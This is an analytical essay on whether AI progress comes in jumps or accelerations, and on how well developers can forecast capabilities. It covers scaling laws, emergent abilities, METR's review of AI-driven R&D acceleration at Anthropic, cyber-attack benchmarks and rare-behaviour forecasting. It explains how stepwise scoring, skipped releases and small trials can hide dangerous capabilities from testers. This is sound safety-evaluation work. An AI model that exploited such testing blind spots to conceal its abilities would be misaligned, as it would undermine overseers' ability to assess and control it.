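Older studies mostly found gradual improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review in which Grace examined progress in fields such as chess, Go and physics simulation. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, usually in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve. She considered these figures optimistic because people tend to study problems where progress is fast.

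*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that a developer in 2023 needed only about 1/22,000 of the compute needed in 2012 for a language model to reach the same performance. That reduction could have come from either hundreds of small improvements or a few enormous ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying their separate effects predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older design, but because the improvements overlapped, together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

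The researchers then compared designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, processes text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has direct access to all the earlier tokens. Its advantage over the LSTM grew as the models got larger.

A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *bC*^(−β) for the new one, where *C* is compute and β is larger than α. To match the old method at compute *C*, the new one needs an amount proportional to *C*^(α/β). The saving is therefore proportional to

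*C*^(1 − α/β)

If α/β were 0.75, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the saving by ten. A method that was eight times as efficient in a small experiment would be 80 times as efficient at that larger scale, without any improvement to the method itself.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measured curves to a typical 2023 training budget of about 10²² operations. They also included a change in how developers split compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for this split that resulted in too little training text, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022.

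| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

Because the savings multiply, each idea's share is calculated using logarithms. The total saving is about 3,360 times, and two ideas account for 88% of it. The researchers conclude that progress has been more uneven than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of design.

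These are extrapolations from very small models, with at most 29 million weights, and the result is sensitive to the measured slope for LSTMs. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better training data may explain some of the gap, since the researchers did no experiments on data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues from experience, without detailed evidence, that data explain a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress.

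Even the transformer looks modest compared with nuclear weapons. Gundlach and colleagues put its advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so the transformer equaled roughly three years of that growth (4.1³ is about 69). They also cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equal to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or a little over a year and a half of growth. On this rough conversion, neither would have counted as a ten-year leap in the AI Impacts study, but both are about the size that could cause trouble for testing.

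The transformer's full value also took years to appear, because developers had to build larger computers to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of this, in which capability equals

min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Suppose both are 100, so capability is 10,000. If a brilliant discovery raises *A* to 10,000, nothing happens at first, because *T* is still the smaller number. Doubling *T* then quadruples capability, where it would only have doubled it before. In a world like this a new idea would make later progress faster without causing an immediate jump.

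That is less comforting now than it would have been in 2017, because companies already own enormous data centres. If the next design has an advantage that grows with scale, most of that advantage could appear in its first full-size training run. Developers might also get little warning from small trials. Someone who measured the transformer's eightfold advantage in a small experiment and assumed it would stay the same would have underestimated its value at 2023 scale by a factor of more than 40. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might do worse than existing ones in small models and better in large ones. Developers can reduce this risk by testing a new method at several sizes and measuring how its advantage changes, which is how the researchers found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

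The past pattern may not continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were working at ever larger scale. If compute stopped growing, they might find different ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the finding could support arguments for or against runaway software progress, depending on other assumptions.

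Researchers also disagree about the ordinary rate of improvement, against which a jump would be measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly threefold or fourfold improvement a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* summarises an analysis of how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The analyst expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 200. With that much uncertainty, people could easily disagree about whether a tenfold improvement in a year was a jump or normal progress.

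### Could AI find the ideas?

The arguments so far mostly assume that people make the discovery. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI might soon make many such discoveries close together.

Pachocki thinks that research on training methods could change as suddenly as OpenAI's results in mathematics did. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 on the company's own code, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4, the model began producing groundbreaking results one after another. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of basic improvements in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

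Developers have missed simple ideas before. The faulty rule for dividing compute between model size and text lasted about two years at some of the best-funded laboratories. It was wrong partly because researchers had worked it out from models that were too small. Correcting it needed no new hardware or deep theory, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7. An AI that could read every relevant paper and question every standard assumption might find more mistakes like that. Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. But he attributes the rapid fall in the company's losses during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation.

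The comparison with mathematics is weakest where ideas need testing. A mathematician or a computer program can check a finished proof step by step, and a correct proof settles the problem, but a training method that looks elegant may fail when someone tries it. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments. If an AI suggested 1,000 promising changes and each needed a trial using 1% of the compute of a full training run, trying them all would take as much compute as ten full runs. Smaller trials would use less compute, but they could miss methods whose benefits grow with scale.

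Training improvements also interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements they studied achieved much less together than their separate results implied, whereas a proof in number theory loses nothing when someone proves a result in geometry. Mathematicians have also accumulated a long list of open problems of varying difficulty, so a modest gain in ability can bring many of them within reach at once. Nobody knows whether pretraining has a similar stock of large improvements still to be found.

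None of this rules out Pachocki's scenario. A capable AI might choose experiments better than people do and get more information from each one. Pachocki has seen unpublished results at one of the leading companies, which is a reason to take him seriously, but he described the avalanche as conceivable and gave no probability. He also doubts that alignment and monitoring research will advance fast enough for companies to use the full speed-up, which is part of his case for common limits on development.

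If many new ideas arrived close together, AI progress might accelerate rather than jump, provided developers added the improvements one at a time. But full training runs are expensive, and a company competing with others would have good reason to put twenty improvements into its next model at once.

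## Has AI progress jumped so far?

If a company did put twenty improvements into one model, that model should lie well above the company's earlier ones on a graph of capability. In a jump, one model is far above the old trend, and later models improve at the old rate from that higher starting point. In an acceleration, the trend gets steeper and stays steeper. The difference is easy to see a few years later, but when the model that stands out is the newest one, nobody can tell which happened until several more have appeared. People first argued about much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 before those later models existed.

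### Reasoning models and pretraining loss

Reasoning models are the earliest case with good figures. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of successive Claude models. He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these pairs for OpenAI's models:

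| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any other model in the table, yet it scored 12 points below o3. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trained o1 and o3 to reason at length without changing how well the underlying model predicted text. OpenAI lists this as a weakness of loss as a measure. Kaplan found a milder version of the pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

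Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale, the 15.5-point difference means o1 could manage tasks eight or nine times as long as GPT-4o could.

That was a jump between those two models, but progress across the industry looked more like an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before. Time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. These dates match the arrival of reasoning models only roughly, but progress stayed fast afterwards. OpenAI also released a preview of o1 about three months before the full version, so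 its users did not get the whole 15.5-point gain at once.

OpenAI's losses, by contrast, fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then hardly moved for almost three years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and in 2026 the loss dropped to about 0.76, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 2.5 for GPT-4 to 2.1. Several models had intermediate losses, so the drop looks like an acceleration in pretraining rather than a jump.

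The shape of the curve may be partly an artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published curve may not correct for this. Suppose each new token covers 10% more text on average. A model that predicts text exactly as well as before then has the same total loss averaged over about 9% fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises by 10%, for example from 0.90 to 0.99. This rise could have hidden a real improvement around that time, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. Another possible cause is the fairly small amount of test data OpenAI used.

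Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, and a result from Microsoft gives some independent support for its recent part. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, close to the figure for the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. A flaw in the test data would affect both companies' results, though. Nobody can compare OpenAI's losses directly with Anthropic's, because the two companies use different data.

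Capability gains could also get larger while loss falls smoothly. Some text is unpredictable, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. OpenAI expects that as models approach this floor, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the difference between the two models' index scores into 2.86 doublings of time horizon. That would raise Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from about 12 hours to 87 hours, or more than two working weeks.

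METR's own measurement was about 16 hours, but Mythos had solved so many of the tasks that the test could hardly measure anything longer. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. The same test still had plenty of room at success rates of 80% or 95%. He also pointed out that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported outside estimates that put it on trend there, but noted that Anthropic's version of the index complicated this comparison.

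These findings are compatible, because a company that is behind its rivals can take a very large step and land exactly on the industry's trend. A forecaster would see nothing unusual, but the company's safety staff, whose experience comes mostly from their own models, would face just as large a step as if the company had been leading the industry.

Computer security gives better evidence of a jump, because an outside body ran the same kind of test on models from two companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber time horizons, the length of hacking tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that these doubled every eight months, which is almost a threefold increase a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly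 exceeded the faster trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI could not say whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

One of the institute's tests is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. No model had finished it before Mythos, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Even a modest improvement at each step can take a model from never finishing to sometimes finishing, and ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models.

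Anthropic had expected it to take another six to 18 months for a rival to release a model with hacking skills similar to those of Mythos, but GPT-5.5 came out within a few weeks. Two companies would not normally make the kind of secret discovery Byrnes expects within weeks of each other. It seems likelier that both had scaled up similar methods. Mythos is therefore decent evidence that large steps happen, at least in some skills, but poor evidence that a principle of intelligence caused this one. Anthropic's forecast was also badly wrong, even though the company had the most information, and people defending computer networks had much less time to prepare than they had been told.

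### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public models were not enough to show whether Mythos was a jump or the start of an acceleration. METR got better evidence from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves.

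METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that scores on the AECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the estimate is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in that year as it would have made in two years at its old rate.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. After reviewing all the evidence, including the interviews, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have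 been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

Ord read the scores differently. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez summarises Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, Ord puts the trend at only about 1.4 times the old one. By a rough calculation, the one-off gain would have to be worth about six months of progress, because a year at 1.9 times the old rate is worth about 23 months of earlier progress and a year at 1.4 times is worth about 17. That is similar to the estimate that Mythos brought eight months of progress in two.

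Unreleased models are the best evidence that AI progress did more than jump once. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If Mythos had been a one-off, these models should have returned to the old rate of improvement. thezvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument hard to maintain. METR also found a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump after including the newer models. Still, three models in about four months are not many, and an acceleration of 1.4 with a jump in the middle remains possible.

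METR used a different method from Ord's but also got an acceleration of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It offered two possible explanations for Anthropic's higher figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up.

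METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Kaplan's figures support this, since Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each. But METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that more spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

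In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight. Even if they were accurate for each person's own work, the twelvefold gain came with roughly a twofold gain in the models, because experiments still have to wait for computers and many fail.

Readers cannot check the main conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the report harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the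 index scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part the public was allowed to see. He may be right, but outsiders then have to trust METR's judgement where Ord's objection applies.

Anthropic also had trouble measuring its own rate of progress. It had set a warning threshold at two years of progress in one year, and its public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models. A threshold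 defined by a growth rate is hard to apply promptly because measuring the rate takes months of data.

### Benchmarks and real work

All these measures depend on tasks that someone can score easily, and those are the tasks at which reinforcement learning works best. AI companies' own research is messier. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gave estimates of how often the company's AI agents completed real research tasks without help:

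| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is fast. But the data do not support either a jump or an acceleration, because figures from only two months cannot show whether the rise was sudden or whether it was faster than in the year before. The agents' abilities were also uneven. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one.

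Naam used company data like these to challenge the benchmark trends. He calculated that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about nine minutes. Estimates based on capability indexes were 33 and 41 times as long, or nearly nine hours for OpenAI. He also found that OpenAI's real time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted, so the gap was widening.

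Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert on a particular system can be as much as ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. The choice of 80% also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded at nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon is probably a couple of hours, several times longer than 16 minutes. Researchers may also hand over harder work as agents improve, which would hold the success rate down.

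His point about growth is more serious than his point about level. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, real work would be less than two years behind the benchmarks. But if the gap keeps widening, the benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration. Four months of data from one company are too little to tell whether it will.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models on 20 November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, as in the earlier data, where time horizons doubled every four months. But when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models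 judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. The update supports continued fast growth on tasks that software can check, but it shows no sign of a jump in judgement, where models are still weak.

Time horizons are very uncertain near the top of the scale. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, twice as long as the leading model of two months earlier, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66. Five hours would put it slightly behind that earlier model, while 66 would make it one of the largest steps on record. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the interval is so wide because METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, and Opus 4.6 could do several of the hardest.

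New tasks help with this, but they make it harder to compare old results with new ones. METR had estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Early in 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR Time Horizons* gives the new estimate as a tenfold increase a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. A reader comparing the two figures could mistake the effect of changing the tasks for faster AI progress.

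In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that people can learn almost nothing from the chart. He objects that the tasks are contrived, that few of them penalize mistakes, and that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of its staff's peers. These are good reasons not to read "16 hours" as a statement about ordinary jobs, but weaker reasons to dismiss a change in the trend, since a fixed set of unrealistic tasks can still show that one model is much better than the last.

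A capability index can also miss a jump. METR warned that growth on the AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematical tests have not risen much faster than before, even though AI is now solving Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. A mathematician would see a jump in those results that does not appear in the index.

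### Why the public sees larger steps

An outside observer sees only the models a company releases. Suppose a company trains five models in a row that score 150, 153, 156, 159 and 162 on a capability index, and releases only the first and the last. Its staff see four steps of three points, while everyone else sees a single step of 12. If a dangerous fault had a warning window eight points wide, the staff would test at least two models inside it, while outsiders would have a 67% chance of testing one.

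The staff may see even smaller steps in capability, because they can save and test a model at several points during its training. METR dated each of Anthropic's models from the day most employees could use it, which is the only date available for an unreleased model. OpenAI's loss curve also includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2.

Releases by other companies fill some of the gaps for the public. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks after Mythos, giving outsiders two models with similar hacking skills to study. But different companies trained them in different ways, so a fault in one may not appear in the other.

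Small internal steps help a developer only with the faults that its own staff can find. Members of the public found many of the jailbreaks that companies have fixed, by trying things that no test team had thought of. When a company skips four releases, outsiders can't test those versions, and the next public model may contain faults that they could have found in a weaker one. Releasing every version would make the public's steps smaller, but it would also give more people each new hacking skill sooner.

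## Can developers predict what a more capable model will do?

A large step between tested models would be less dangerous if the developer could predict what the new model would do. How well developers can do this depends on what they are trying to predict. A company planning a model with ten times the compute of its last one can forecast the new model's pretraining loss quite well. Forecasting a skill, such as whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended network, is much harder. Even if the company forecast that skill correctly, it still wouldn't know whether defenders would repair their networks before attackers got a similar model.

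### Why loss is the easiest to forecast

Researchers forecast loss with scaling laws, formulas for how loss falls as developers add compute, data or weights. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the typical form:

*L* = *αC*^(−*β*)

Here *C* is compute and *L* is the part of the loss that training can remove. Developers find *α* and *β* by training small models. If *β* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies *L* by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. If *L* is 0.50 for a model trained with 10²⁰ operations, it should be about 0.45 at 10²¹ and 0.40 at 10²². A developer who has measured those three values can extend the curve and predict an *L* of about 0.32 at 10²⁴, without training a model with that much compute. Wei, Tay and colleagues noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that curves like this had held over a more than ten-million-fold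 range.

Loss is so regular partly because it is an average over a vast number of tokens. A model gets better at predicting different kinds of text at different times, and a sudden improvement on a few tokens barely changes the average. Suppose some skill matters for only one token in 100,000, and a new model raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of them falls by ln 90, or about 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.000045. That drop would be too small to notice on a graph, even though the new model has a skill the old one lacked.

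The forecast also assumes the developer keeps using the same method. A new design can change the slope of the line, as the transformer did. Later training can also make a model far more capable without changing its loss, as it did with OpenAI's o1.

People inside and outside the AI companies understood this limitation years ago. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described how a model's general performance is predictable but its performance on specific tasks can change abruptly. It added that a model's creators may not know most of what it can do, even after training it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compared investing in a larger model to buying a "mystery box", because a company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can't predict which ones.

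### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³.

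Developers have also underestimated what larger models could do. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it did better than guessing.

Some training methods went from harmful to helpful as models grew. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks, but made a model with 68 billion weights better at them. A developer who had tried the method only on small models would have dropped it. Other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design, so the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed.

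A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the models had been improving smoothly all along and that the scoring had hidden it. For example, a ten-step task might earn a point only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

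| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Even a large improvement in the model's success rate at each step, from 0.50 to 0.70, hardly changes its score for the whole task. A similar improvement from 0.80 to 0.99 takes it from usually failing to usually succeeding. Small tests make the change look even more abrupt. A model with a 0.001 chance of success on each question will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time, so it usually appears unable to do the task at all.

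Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the sudden gains became smooth. When they asked many more questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also deliberately created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

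Wei and colleagues had warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six of their tasks, small models were already giving the right answer a higher probability while their scores stayed flat, but this did not help the researchers predict the model size at which scores would rise. They also pointed out that many of the sudden gains were on questions with a single short answer, where there are no per-step probabilities to multiply.

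Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the new work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence, and later experiments support them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same data. On eight of twelve benchmarks the models improved steadily as their loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems, they did no better than guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. (That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's losses, because the data are different.)

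On the exam questions, Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better, but it can improve just because a model becomes less overconfident, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. On questions with four options, a model that puts 100% on a random option averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that puts 25% on every option scores 0.75.

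*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found a different kind of unpredictability in small models trained to add numbers. The researchers trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The results fell into clusters instead of spreading evenly around an average, even with a continuous score. If large models behave the same way, a forecast based on average results could describe a model that rarely occurs.

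Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the known examples of emergent abilities in language models were probably products of how the models were scored, though they didn't claim that such abilities are impossible. Their explanation now looks right for many of the examples but not all.

### Does a jump in the score matter for safety?

A jump that disappears when researchers choose a different score can still be dangerous, because for many dangers the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one. If stealing a database takes ten stages, an attacker who completes only nine fails to steal it. The harm can therefore rise as suddenly as the all-or-nothing score does, even if every underlying skill improves smoothly.

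A small improvement in accuracy on each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing the AI Security Institute's 32-step network attack. On the simple model above, Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts correspond to about 96% accuracy on each step. A model with 90% accuracy on each step would finish only about 3% of the time and would most likely fail all ten attempts. Testers who recorded only complete attacks could see no successes from the weaker model and several from the stronger one.

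Schaeffer and colleagues add a way to anticipate this. A tester who scores each step separately can watch accuracy rise from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8 while the model still almost never finishes, and can estimate when it will. This partial credit widens the warning window described earlier by making the fault visible sooner.

The method assumes that the steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged is false in practice. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and a new version learns to notice a failed step and retry it once. If the second try is as good as the first, accuracy per step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. A tester who measured only first attempts would miss this change.

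Testers also have to know what the steps are. They can list the steps of a network attack because people have carried out thousands of such attacks, but they can't do the same for a dangerous ability that no one has thought of.

### How often do skills follow a curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the others, models got worse as loss fell, or got better and then worse. Other scores were too noisy to show a clear trend, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

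Small changes in the experiment could also change the result. Two research teams trained models on some of the same data and tested them on the same common-sense questions. One team's scores followed a clean curve, while the other's rose and fell. The second team's version of the test offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. In another comparison, which training data looked better depended on the text researchers used to measure loss.

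Lourie and colleagues studied only existing results from two projects, and they thought better methods might make forecasts more reliable. They then worked with Hu and colleagues on one such method, a small neural network trained on the records of 144 training runs. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network predicted accuracy on 66 tasks for the rest of the run with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The standard curves had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers had given them the true future loss. The standard curves' error was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families as on models from familiar ones.

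A developer could use a forecast like this to decide whether to stop a training run. But the forecast is possible only once the run has started, and the network learned from models with at most a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. It also predicts scores only on existing benchmarks.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a performance limit fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. They collected scores for thousands of models on six benchmarks and set the limit, for each level of pretraining compute, at the accuracy they estimated only the top 2% of models would exceed. On four benchmarks, which mostly tested knowledge and reasoning, the limit held, and the share of newer models above it was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. In mathematics, newer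 models kept exceeding the old limit, and in instruction following the limit shifted by a smaller amount.

These results are encouraging for some skills, but the test was easy. The later periods, which Zhang and colleagues used to check the limits, lasted only about three months each. They also compared models only at compute levels that both periods had reached, so they weren't predicting how a model larger than any before it would perform. They noted that a new kind of training or design could raise the limit at any level of compute. Their method would detect this only after the new models had been scored, so it couldn't forecast the change.

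### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some of the most useful forecasts are about existing models. A company may test a model on a few thousand questions and then release it to users who ask billions. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that behaviour so rare that testers would almost never see it will happen regularly at this scale.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures, but it treats every safe answer alike. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question that got a safe answer once might get a dangerous one on another try. They measure the probability of a dangerous answer to each question, even if it is one in a million, and then look at how the highest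 probabilities grow as they include more questions.

They found that this growth follows a regular pattern. Write the highest probability as *e*^(−*x*). Each time the number of questions increases tenfold, *x* shrinks by about the same factor. Suppose the worst question in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then *x* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. If it keeps falling by a third, the forecast looks like this:

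| Number of questions | *x* | Highest chance of a dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements from the test, and the rest are extrapolations. A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 questions would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten riskiest questions, since ordinary questions provide little information about extreme ones.

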